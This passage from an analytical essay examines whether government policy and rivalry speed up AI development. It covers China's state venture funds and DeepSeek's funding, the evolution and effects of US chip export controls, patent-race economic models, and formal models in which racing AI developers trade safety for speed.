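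It is hard to credit the plan with starting this investment, because the funds' spending on AI has grown steadily since 2015, two years before the plan. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, date the growth of state venture capital to 2014 and examine how a reform of China's budget law brought it about. Subnational governments set up an average of 238 funds a year from 2013 to 2018, but only 115 a year since 2019, because the economy slowed and the rules became stricter. State funds put 23 per cent of their money into AI, hardly more than private funds' 21 per cent.

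Beraja and colleagues found that, at the time of investment, companies chosen by private funds had produced three times as much software as those chosen by state funds. The privately backed companies were still ahead in total output at the end of 2023, although output at the state-backed companies had grown faster, by about 500 per cent. A company that starts small can grow faster in percentage terms while adding fewer products. For example, a company that goes from two products to 12 grows by 500 per cent, while one that goes from six to 30 grows by only 400 per cent but adds more than twice as many products.

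The state-backed companies might also have grown without the money. Fund managers chose them because they looked promising, and no comparison here is as clean as the one between police contracts with more and less data. The economists acknowledge that it is still unclear whether the returns justify the investment. A better study may become harder because few companies without state funding may soon be left for comparison. About one in three Chinese start-ups received direct investment from state-owned institutions between 2019 and 2023, according to KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*.

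The same data offer some evidence on whether state investment influences private investors. Of the AI companies founded after 2010 that received both state and private money, about 71 per cent got state money first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a state fund had invested in the company directly than when the money had come through another fund, especially if the company had few products. This suggests that investors see direct state investment as a sign that a company suits the government's plans. But state funds may simply invest at an earlier stage than private ones, which would produce the same order even if private investors ignored the state's choices.

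Local officials have competed to set up funds, many of which are instructed or encouraged to invest in their own area. Such funds can finance good companies in poor provinces that private investors never visit. They can also lead several cities to finance near-identical companies, and they give officials opportunities for corruption. Nobody has yet worked out whether the gains outweigh the waste.

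The evidence on subsidised compute is thinner, but it suggests that a government can buy many chips without getting much research out of them. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites media reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may have been idle. State-owned telecommunications companies had invested heavily in data centres and often managed them badly.

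Training takes years to show results. A student who began a first degree in 2018 would usually have been too young to lead a research group by 2025, so training would have contributed little to the 2025 targets. Recruiting established researchers from abroad works faster, but it mostly moves talent from one country to another. A convincing study of training would compare universities that opened AI degrees early with similar ones that opened them later, and follow the graduates for a decade.

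### DeepSeek's private origins

DeepSeek is evidence against the view that the plan produced China's leading laboratories, because its money came from trading shares. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer. By the end of 2017, almost all of High-Flyer's trading strategies used AI models, according to 鉅亨網's *AI界最強鯰魚！DeepSeek兩年衝出兆元身價 市場為何又開始懷疑？*. The State Council had published its plan only five months earlier, and the work must have started well before that. DeepSeek was founded in July 2023, and Fortune (2026) describes it as owned by High-Flyer.

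Two state investment funds had approached DeepSeek by February 2025, after its R1 model caused a sensation in January, according to Euro2day's *H Αlibaba εξετάζει επένδυση στην DeepSeek*. The company did not complete a round of outside funding until June 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan, as Jiang and Chen report in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*. The state's AI investment fund took part and was the only outside investor to keep voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*.

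The strongest claim for the plan is therefore wrong in DeepSeek's case, but some weaker claims could still be true. Liang studied at Zhejiang University, a public institution, and High-Flyer made AI its main direction only in 2018, when the government was already clearly enthusiastic about it. State support may also have mattered more to other laboratories. DeepSeek's success shows that a private company in China could become a leading AI developer without the state's venture money.

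In a 2024 interview quoted by AI Frontiers, DeepSeek's Liang said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. By 2026, DeepSeek did need money, to pay for a large increase in computing capacity. That October it was completing a second funding round of about 100 billion yuan, with the battery maker CATL and the internet company Tencent among the largest investors, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026). It still had far less money than OpenAI and Anthropic, which have each raised more than $100 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*.

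### The United States and other countries

The American government leaves most of the spending to companies. Under the Biden administration, it put about $6 billion into AI research projects in two years, according to Beraja and colleagues. Four American technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, more than 200 times the government's annual amount and more than three times what Chinese state funds put into AI companies in over two decades.

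The Trump administration has tried to speed these companies up through the lighter regulation and faster permits in its Action Plan. In November 2025 it also launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to link federal supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research. If permits are delaying a new data centre, changing the rules could matter more than a large grant. But the companies' spending was already rising steeply before the Action Plan, so its growth since then, like China's early success with its sales target, is weak evidence that government policy had an effect.

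Other governments mostly try to supply compute. In January 2025 the British government promised to expand public research compute twentyfold by 2030. The European Commission announced a plan the next month to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. India's cabinet approved a programme of about 104 billion rupees in 2024, part of which gives researchers and start-ups cheaper access to chips. The Gulf states can offer more capital and energy. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns an AI company, Humain, and Abu Dhabi's G42 is building a large computing campus with OpenAI and other American partners. It is too early to say whether these promises and purchases have sped up research.

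### How the chip rules have changed

The American government has also tried to slow China down. In October 2022 it restricted sales of AI chips and the tools for making them, and it has revised these controls repeatedly since. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes how Nvidia responded to the early versions by designing new chips that stayed just inside the limits.

| Date | Change in the rules | What followed |
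|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chips by arithmetic speed and by the speed of their links to other chips | Nvidia sold the A800 and H800, which had slower links |
| October 2023 | Much stricter limits on arithmetic speed | Nvidia sold the H20, with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but fast memory |
| December 2024 | Tighter limits on chipmaking tools | China found more kinds of tool hard to buy |
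| January 2025 | The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, with limits for most of the world | The Trump administration declined to enforce it |
| April 2025 | A licence requirement for the H20 | Legal sales of the H20 stopped |
| January 2026 | Licences that reopened a route for H200 sales | Orders were slow to go through |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting compute to Chinese companies through foreign data centres | Data centres had to check who their customers were |

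US chip controls have not moved in a consistent direction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) observes that in January 2026 the government was easing sales of the H200 while Congress grew more interested in restricting remote access to advanced chips, which sent mixed signals about US goals.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could avoid the controls on shipments by renting chips in another country. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the United States may have had reasons to allow this: it let Washington see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud providers and left something to restrict later.

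The new rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An Nvidia H100, a leading chip from 2022, scores nearly 16,000 on this measure, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. That is low compared with the hundreds of thousands of chips that frontier developers now use. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for customers based in the United States. A data centre that already rents more than the limit to Chinese companies has 90 days to get a licence.

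### How much compute the controls have cost China

ChinaTalk estimates that China has chips with the combined peak arithmetic speed of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That would be about 14 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers have supplied worldwide.

| Source of compute | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
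|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese suppliers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

Only the figure for legal purchases is close to a direct count, because the sellers publish accounts. The smuggling estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single case. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which tried to list individual systems, covered only 10 to 20 per cent of China's computing performance, and Chinese owners have become more secretive. A second ChinaTalk estimate, which started from the compute that Chinese models would need, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods rely on many guesses.

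On these figures, slightly more than half of China's compute came from smuggling or from renting abroad. Chinese companies clearly got around the controls, although smuggled chips cost more and come without Nvidia's support. ChinaTalk doubts that these companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because signals are delayed over long distances. This seems wrong, because the chips that constantly exchange data during training can all sit in the same data centre, however far away the engineers are.

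Chinese companies have much less money than American ones, so China's small share of world compute does not measure the effect of the controls. The best evidence that the controls had a large effect comes from chip manufacturing. Extreme ultraviolet machines print the finest patterns on chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. AI Frontiers argues that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first machine in 2019 if Washington had not persuaded the Dutch government to block the sale. With more of these machines, SMIC would probably have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. This is a judgement about what would have happened, but it starts from a real order that was blocked.

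In June 2026 testimony, David Feith, who supports the controls, said that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. The gap is real, but how much of it the controls caused has to be inferred, since Nvidia was already far ahead before 2022.

### Effects on Chinese models and research

The effect on the models seems to have been much smaller. By July 2025, AI Frontiers judged that the chip controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese model quality. The controls may have done more to limit how many people could use the models. DeepSeek had to restrict access after releasing R1, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand. But the AI Frontiers judgement compares China's progress with America's, so it does not rule out that Chinese models would have caught up or moved ahead with unlimited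 chips.

DeepSeek's success is also weaker evidence against the controls than people often assume. The company used Nvidia's H800 for V3 and R1. That chip was nearly as fast as the H100 and legal until October 2023, so R1 is mainly evidence about the loose first version of the rules. Later models may be even weaker evidence that Chinese companies can cope with weak chips. According to Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue has claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China. If he is right, these models show how badly the controls have failed to keep Chinese companies from using banned chips.

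An earlier paper, *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), has a similar problem. It argues that Chinese companies were still getting banned chips and that they were using better software to make up for the limits of permitted ones. Both could be true, but the more banned chips a company had, the harder it is to tell from its models how much the software helped.

A shortage of chips may have pushed Chinese researchers towards methods that use less compute, which would make the controls partly self-defeating. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs of this on GitHub, where programmers copy, or "fork", each other's code. They tracked forks in the weeks around four American policy announcements, including the controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024. Forks of language-model code rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers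 they classed as Chinese, and by 0.012 among those they classed as American.

Jin and colleagues classified activity very crudely, counting everything up to and including hour 17 of the day as Chinese and everything later as American. If those hours are in Universal Time, as GitHub's records are, the whole European working day and much of the American morning count as Chinese. An unrelated event in the same weeks could also produce the pattern. DeepSeek released V3, for example, 24 days after the December 2024 controls.

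Jin and colleagues also counted papers about saving compute, memory or training costs, and found that China's number rose relative to America's after the 2022 controls. But they compared numbers of papers rather than shares of each country's AI research, and Chinese AI research was growing quickly anyway. If China published 100 such papers and the United States 80, and both then doubled their output on every subject, China's lead would rise from 20 papers to 40 without any change in emphasis. It is plausible, though not established, that chip controls caused the rise, since companies short of chips have an obvious reason to economise. But these companies are also short of capital, as Kyle Chan points out, which gives them a reason to economise that the chip controls do not explain.

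### Whether the controls helped Chinese chipmakers

The controls probably both helped and hurt Chinese chipmakers. Limits on foreign chips gave Huawei and its competitors customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia, but limits on chipmaking tools made it harder to supply them. Huawei has produced about 1.25 million of its two main AI chips since early 2024, according to figures in ChinaTalk, and Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon have each sold at least 170,000.

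A large part of what ChinaTalk counts as Chinese compute may have been made in Taiwan. AI Frontiers reports that until 2024 a shell company illegally obtained more than two million chips for Huawei from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. By comparison, the American commerce secretary expected Huawei to make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025.

China also wanted its own chips long before 2022. Officials had made technological self-reliance a national priority by 2016, and the State Council complained in its 2017 plan that the country lacked high-end chips. The bans must have made the effort more urgent, but it is unclear how many of today's Chinese chips exist because of them. This matters for future policy because every Nvidia chip that Washington allows into China gives Chinese companies more compute now and takes a sale away from Huawei.

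The November 2026 rule could provide better evidence than any earlier rule. Some Chinese companies rent a lot of compute in Southeast Asia and others rent very little, so the rule should hurt the first group much more. If that group's models start to arrive later or improve more slowly than the second group's, the difference would show fairly directly how much compute affects progress. The comparison would work only if the United States enforces the rule and the companies do not find another way to get the chips.

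## Economic models of whether rivalry speeds up research

Economists can use mathematical models to calculate how adding or removing a competitor changes the speed of research. Since the late 1970s they have done this with models of patent races, in which several companies pursue the same invention and the first to succeed gets the patent. The effect of rivalry depends heavily on details such as when the companies pay for their research and how much they can see of each other's progress.

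### More laboratories, shorter waits

The simplest model gives each laboratory a constant hazard rate, *h*, which is the chance per unit of time that it makes the breakthrough if it has not already done so. With *h* = 0.1 a year, a laboratory working alone has an expected wait of 1/*h*, or 10 years. If *n* laboratories work independently, their hazard rates add up to *nh*. The chance that none has succeeded by time *t* is e^(−*nht*), and the expected wait for the first breakthrough is 1/(*nh*).

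| Laboratories | Expected wait | Time saved by the last to join | Total spending, if each spends $1 billion at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | – | $1 billion |
| 2 | 5 years | 5 years | $2 billion |
| 3 | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | $3 billion |
| 4 | 2.5 years | 0.8 years | $4 billion |

The second laboratory saves five years for its billion dollars, and the fourth saves only ten months. A tenth would save about six weeks.

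Total spending rises in proportion to the number of laboratories only if they pay at the start. If each instead spends $100 million a year until one of them succeeds, the expected total is $1 billion however many there are. One laboratory would take ten years on average, while four would together spend four times as much per year but finish in a quarter of the time.

This assumes that the laboratories' chances of success are independent. If they all follow the same approach, and it would work for all of them at the same moment, four laboratories take 10 years, just as one would. AI companies are somewhere between these two cases. They read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so four of them probably speed up the field by much less than a factor of four.

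### How hard each laboratory works

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, let each laboratory choose its effort in response to its rivals. It pays an amount *x* at the start, which buys a hazard rate *h*(*x*). Its expected profit is:

*W* × *h*(*x*) ÷ (*h*(*x*) + *a* + *r*) − *x*

Here *W* is the value of the prize, *a* is the combined hazard rate of the rivals and *r* is the interest rate, which makes a later prize worth less. Another rival raises *a*, so the laboratory is less likely to win for the same spending. Loury concluded that each laboratory spends less as rivals are added. The breakthrough still comes sooner, because the extra laboratories more than make up for the reduced effort of each.

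Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation of *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed the timing of the costs and got the opposite result for each competitor. In their model a laboratory may pay a fixed amount *F* at the start, but it also pays *x* per year until somebody wins:

(*W* × *h*(*x*) − *x*) ÷ (*h*(*x*) + *a* + *r*) − *F*

Each laboratory now spends more as rivals are added, and *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) explains why. A laboratory that wins today gains the prize but gives up its place in the race, which also had value. Stronger rivals make that place worth less, so winning today is a bigger gain and justifies more effort. Heavy spending is also less risky because the laboratory's payments stop as soon as anyone succeeds.

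A numerical example shows how much this can matter. In it, the prize is worth 100, the interest rate is 10 per cent, and costs rise with the square of the hazard rate. Costs are scaled so that a laboratory working alone would choose a hazard rate of 0.1 in either model.

| Laboratories | Wait with fixed effort | Wait if they pay at the start | Wait if they pay until someone wins |
|---|---|---|---|
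| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 5.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 4 | 2.5 years | 3.2 years | 1.9 years |

With four laboratories instead of one, each spends 39 per cent less if it pays for its research at the start, but 75 per cent more per year if it pays until someone wins. The field as a whole speeds up in both cases, so a developer cutting its effort when a new rival appears does not show that rivalry slows the field.

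AI developers have both kinds of cost, since they build data centres in advance and pay salaries and electricity bills as they go. A data centre keeps some of its value even if a rival wins the race, because its owner can use the chips to serve customers or rent them out. AI is therefore probably closer to Lee and Wilde's model than the huge upfront spending suggests.

Faster research can still be wasteful. In Loury's model, each laboratory spends more than would be best for society because it ignores how its effort reduces its rivals' chances of winning. Too many laboratories also enter the race.

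### When laggards give up

Hill and Stein (2025) explain in *Race to the Bottom* that in these models past spending has no effect on the current chance of success, so no team can visibly pull ahead and all of them compete vigorously. AI companies, by contrast, learn a good deal about their positions from each other's releases.

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) studied a race in which a company's chance of success grows with its experience. The race is profitable for one company, but not for two that both stay in until the end. A company that starts a day early will always have a day's more experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. Its rival will then have to quit. Both can foresee this, so the late starter quits immediately, even though luck plays a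 part in discovery and it might have won.

That result depends on the follower being unable to overtake. Fudenberg and colleagues also modelled a race in which a company can move one step at low cost or two steps at high cost, and sees its rival's latest move only afterwards. If two companies are level near the finish, both move at full speed. If one is two or more steps behind, it drops out, and the leader slows to the pace it would choose alone.

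When the leader is one step ahead, the follower may catch up while the leader is saving money, so both have to be unpredictable. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a single step costs 5 and a double step costs 20. If the leader has three steps left and the follower has four, the formulas give the follower a 78 per cent chance of quitting in that period and the leader a two-thirds chance of taking the single step.

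Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, similarly found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. When they allowed for technological uncertainty in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), they found that the leader worked harder than the follower, and both worked harder as the gap narrowed.

Grossman and Shapiro got much the same result from a race with two stages, such as research followed by development. In their simulations, a follower that stayed in the race never worked harder after falling behind, although they showed that it could in theory. A follower was most likely to quit if its fixed costs were high or the prize was small. Frontier AI has very high fixed costs, but the prize may be enormous, so it is hard to say which matters more.

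Dividing the 10-year project into two stages, each with a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, shows how much quitting slows the field. One laboratory alone still needs 10 years on average. Two need an average of 6.25 years if both keep going at the same pace, but 7.5 years if the loser of the first stage quits. In this example, even a rival that quits saves time, though less than one that persists.

Two close rivals should therefore speed each other up, while a distant follower should have little effect on the leader. In Fudenberg and colleagues' step-by-step race, a bigger prize makes companies compete harder when they are level or one step apart, but has no effect when the gap is wider. A government that declares AI decisive for national power might therefore make companies with a rival close behind compete harder, but have no effect on a leader whose rivals are far behind.

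If the economic models are right, leading American AI companies probably feel more pressure from each other than from China, whose best AI systems have trailed by an average of seven months. But the economic models can't show whether seven months is a small gap, because that depends on how much of the race is left and how quickly the follower can catch up.

Chinese developers have also kept competing for years while behind, which suggests that coming second in AI still brings rewards. A company can sell a good model without having the best one, and state support may make the company less sensitive to losses.

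Laboratory experiments give mixed support to the idea that falling behind discourages competitors. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, found that more competition led participants who were level to invest more in research and those who were behind to invest less. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, found that falling behind led players to take more risks, but players could choose only between safe and unsafe development and could not quit.

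Secrecy can keep a follower in the race, because the leader cannot respond to progress it has not seen. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, as the delay in seeing a rival's progress shrinks towards zero, even the smallest lead makes the follower drop out. More openness about progress could therefore make a lopsided race less intense, but it would not do so for a race between equals. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) add a shared risk of disaster and find that hidden progress also makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

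### The inverted U

Patent-race models concern a single prize, but most companies already sell products and innovate to improve their position. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues argued in *Competition and Innovation* (2005) that innovation in such markets first rises and then falls as competition increases.

Their mechanism starts with the same difference between level companies and laggards. Suppose a technological leader earns 10 and a laggard earns nothing, while level companies each earn 4 if competition between them is mild and 1 if it is fierce. A level company that moves ahead gains 6 under mild competition and 9 under fierce. A laggard that catches up gains 4 under mild competition but only 1 under fierce. Tougher competition therefore gives level companies more reason to do research and laggards less.

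The curve bends because competition also changes how many industries are level. When competition is mild, level companies have little reason to break away, so many industries stay level, and a little more competition increases innovation. When competition is fierce, level companies soon break away, leaving most industries with a leader and a discouraged laggard, so further competition reduces innovation overall.

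Aghion and colleagues tested this with British companies' patents at the American patent office. They gave more weight to patents that later patents cited, and treated lower profit margins as a sign of more competition. They found the inverted U. In their 2002 working paper, they also predicted that the curve would be steeper in industries where companies were closer together technologically, and the data fitted this prediction.

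Later studies of American manufacturing did not find the same curve. *Competition and Innovation* (Hashmi, 2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and patents. Successful inventions can raise profit margins, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect, so Hashmi used exchange rates to isolate changes in foreign competition. *Competition & Innovation* (Correa and Ornaghi, 2014) used both patents and productivity and found no sign that competition holds innovation back.

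The theory can accommodate some of this disagreement, since competition should discourage research more in industries with larger technological gaps. But a theory that fits a rising, falling or humped curve is hard to refute. The estimated shape also depends on the statistical method. A quadratic curve that rises and then levels off must eventually turn down, even if the real relationship stays flat. The evidence is stronger for a difference between companies level with their rivals and those that lag behind than for a single ideal amount of competition.

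The effect of competition on innovation also depends on whether inventors have exclusive rights to their inventions. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of the theory and evidence, found no prediction that holds under all market conditions. If the inventor can exclude imitators, competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate, because a monopolist's new product replaces profits it already earns, while a newcomer has no such profits to lose. If rivals can independently develop and use the same invention, more competition generally weakens the incentive, because each company expects a smaller share of the benefit.

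Advanced AI looks closer to the second case, since several companies have developed models with similar abilities and no patent has stopped the others. Secrecy and the cost of compute still give a leader some protection, and even a few months as the sole leader may be worth a great deal to a company.

### What the models leave out for AI

Results in AI often spill over to rivals, but the basic race models don't allow for this. In the two-stage example, if the winner of the first stage publishes its method, both laboratories can start the second stage at once. The expected wait then falls from 6.25 years to five if they work as hard as before. They may not, because a company that expects to read its rival's results has less reason to fund its own research. Gilbert deliberately leaves such spillovers out of his survey. Sharing speeds up the field only if the benefit of using each other's work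 outweighs the loss of effort, and a model can't show whether it does without measurements.

The basic models also assume that a new laboratory takes nothing from the others. Advanced chips are scarce, so a new AI company may leave existing ones with fewer. If the hazard rate is proportional to the number of chips, splitting a fixed supply between two independent laboratories leaves the combined rate at 0.1 and the expected wait at 10 years. If the rate grows with the square of the number of chips, because big training runs are disproportionately useful, each laboratory has a quarter of the original rate. The combined rate then halves, and the expected wait doubles to 20 years. Splitting the chips shortens the wait only if returns diminish, so that two medium-sized efforts achieve more than one large one. Over a longer period, rivalry may also increase the supply of chips.

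AI that helps with AI research would make an early lead more valuable. In the two-stage example, a laboratory that is one stage behind still has a 25 per cent chance of winning if both keep going. Suppose that completing the first stage produces an AI system that makes the second stage ten times as fast, with a hazard rate of 2 a year. The follower's chance then falls below 5 per cent. Both laboratories therefore have a strong reason to hurry through the first stage, and whichever loses it has an equally strong reason to quit.

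Rivalry would also save time mainly in the first stage. A second laboratory cuts the expected time to complete it from five years to two and a half. Once a laboratory has the research system, it needs six months on average to finish alone, so even a rival with the same system would save only three months.

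## Formal models in which speed costs safety

In the patent-race models, a laboratory that hurries may waste money but endangers nobody. Economists and political scientists have since built models in which hurrying raises the chance of a disaster that hurts the winner as well as the losers. Competition increases the risk in nearly all of these models, but their results differ on whether a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one and whether it helps if rivals can see each other's progress.

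### Giving up precautions to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so taking more precautions puts a team at a disadvantage. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

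A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it on average. Or it can cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D* and win, which is worth almost *s* − *D*. It accepts defeat as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses:

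*s* = min(1, *D*/*e*)

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead allows more safety is therefore correct in this model. But the model's leader can use its lead only for safety, whereas a real company could use it to earn more money or get further ahead. Halving the enmity improves safety exactly as much as doubling the lead, which gives some support to people who would rather improve relations with a rival than outrun it.

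### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also considered *n* teams with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, capability affects who wins more than cutting corners does. Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own, and all choose the same safety level, *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

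The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually increase the risk. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning has less to lose by making its victory dangerous, and a leader with four rivals probably has one close behind. But extra teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. At *μ* = 10, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

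More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. Such teams choose a moderate level of caution, while teams that learn they are in a close race drop most of their precautions. However, knowing every team's capability is sometimes safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams, low enmity and little reward for skill (*e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.5), the risk is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if both teams know both capabilities.

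The model is a weak argument for secrecy between AI companies because each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what a rival does. A company that could watch its rivals and respond might be more careful, for reasons that appear in the later models.

### When safer technology raises the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can then deploy it without risk. Losing to the rival lowers a state's payoff by *e*, and a disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1.

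Safer technology sometimes leads to more disasters, because states have less reason to wait before deploying it. In an example with an enmity of 0.3 and one state ahead, both states wait to deploy their most powerful versions if each attempt has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, only the follower waits, and below about 17 per cent, both deploy immediately.

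If engineers reduce the danger from 22 per cent per attempt to 15 per cent, and the draft's other settings stay the same, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 per cent to about 16 per cent. This happens because states that were waiting now deploy. Economists call this risk compensation, as when drivers with better brakes go faster. Once both states are deploying their most powerful versions, further safety improvements do reduce the risk. Bitter enemies reach that point sooner, so safety research is more likely to help them than to help mild rivals.

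Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race can be safer than a lopsided one. A follower that is hostile and fairly capable would rather gamble on an unsafe version than lose, and it becomes more careful if it catches up. A follower that is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have much chance, waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up. They think that the United Kingdom would be unlikely to cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Russia might.

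In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a bigger lead over a known rival never makes disaster more likely. The results differ because their follower can calculate whether cutting corners will win, while in *Safety Not Guaranteed* the leader's attempt may fail by chance, so the follower always has some hope. Export controls that widen the American lead could therefore make China give up on some dangerous technology or make it more willing to gamble. Which is more likely depends on how bad Chinese leaders think losing would be, and a model cannot determine that.

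### A fixed budget for speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed, and the risk of doom once somebody builds AGI is higher. Above a critical number of companies, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a company, but companies still race.

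A simplified example shows how sensible companies could end up in such a race. Suppose AGI has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs every company 20, and otherwise gives the winner a prize of 100. With four equally matched companies, each expects a prize worth 12.5 and a loss of 10, so each expects to gain from the race. With ten, the expected prize falls to 5 and the expected loss stays at 10, so every company would prefer that nobody raced. But a company that drops out still faces almost the whole risk and gives up its chance of the prize.

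When each company gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the risk that it brings doom rises on one side of the critical number and falls on the other. A limit on compute could therefore reduce the danger in one industry and increase it in another. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, regulation of resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help, but only in some circumstances.

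### Two companies and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh model a race between two companies that can change speed along the way. Each chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* that is slower than full speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above the threshold, both companies face a hazard rate of disaster, and a disaster permanently ends their profits.

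At full speed, a company's own progress makes its profits grow at rate *α*, and its rival's progress makes them shrink at a smaller rate, *β*. Companies are racing if they always go at full speed, and pacing if they advance along the threshold once both have reached it. Which strategy is stable depends on the "effective hazard", a rate that summarises the danger of racing onwards from the threshold. If the hazard rate is the same at every distance above the threshold, the effective hazard equals that rate.

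For example, suppose *α* is 20 per cent a year, *β* is 15 per cent, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. Both companies' profits then grow at 5 per cent a year if they race together and at 2.5 per cent if they pace.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 2.5% a year | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 2.5% to 10% a year | Racing or pacing |
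| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 10% a year | Only pacing |

Below the first cutoff, the companies gain more from the extra growth that racing brings than they lose from the danger. Above the second, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival always races. Between the two, both companies would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about alone, so they race if each expects the other to keep racing.

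A leader may keep racing even when it would lose little by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader keeps racing because slowing until its rival catches up, and then having to race anyway, would leave it 1.5 per cent worse off than racing from the start.

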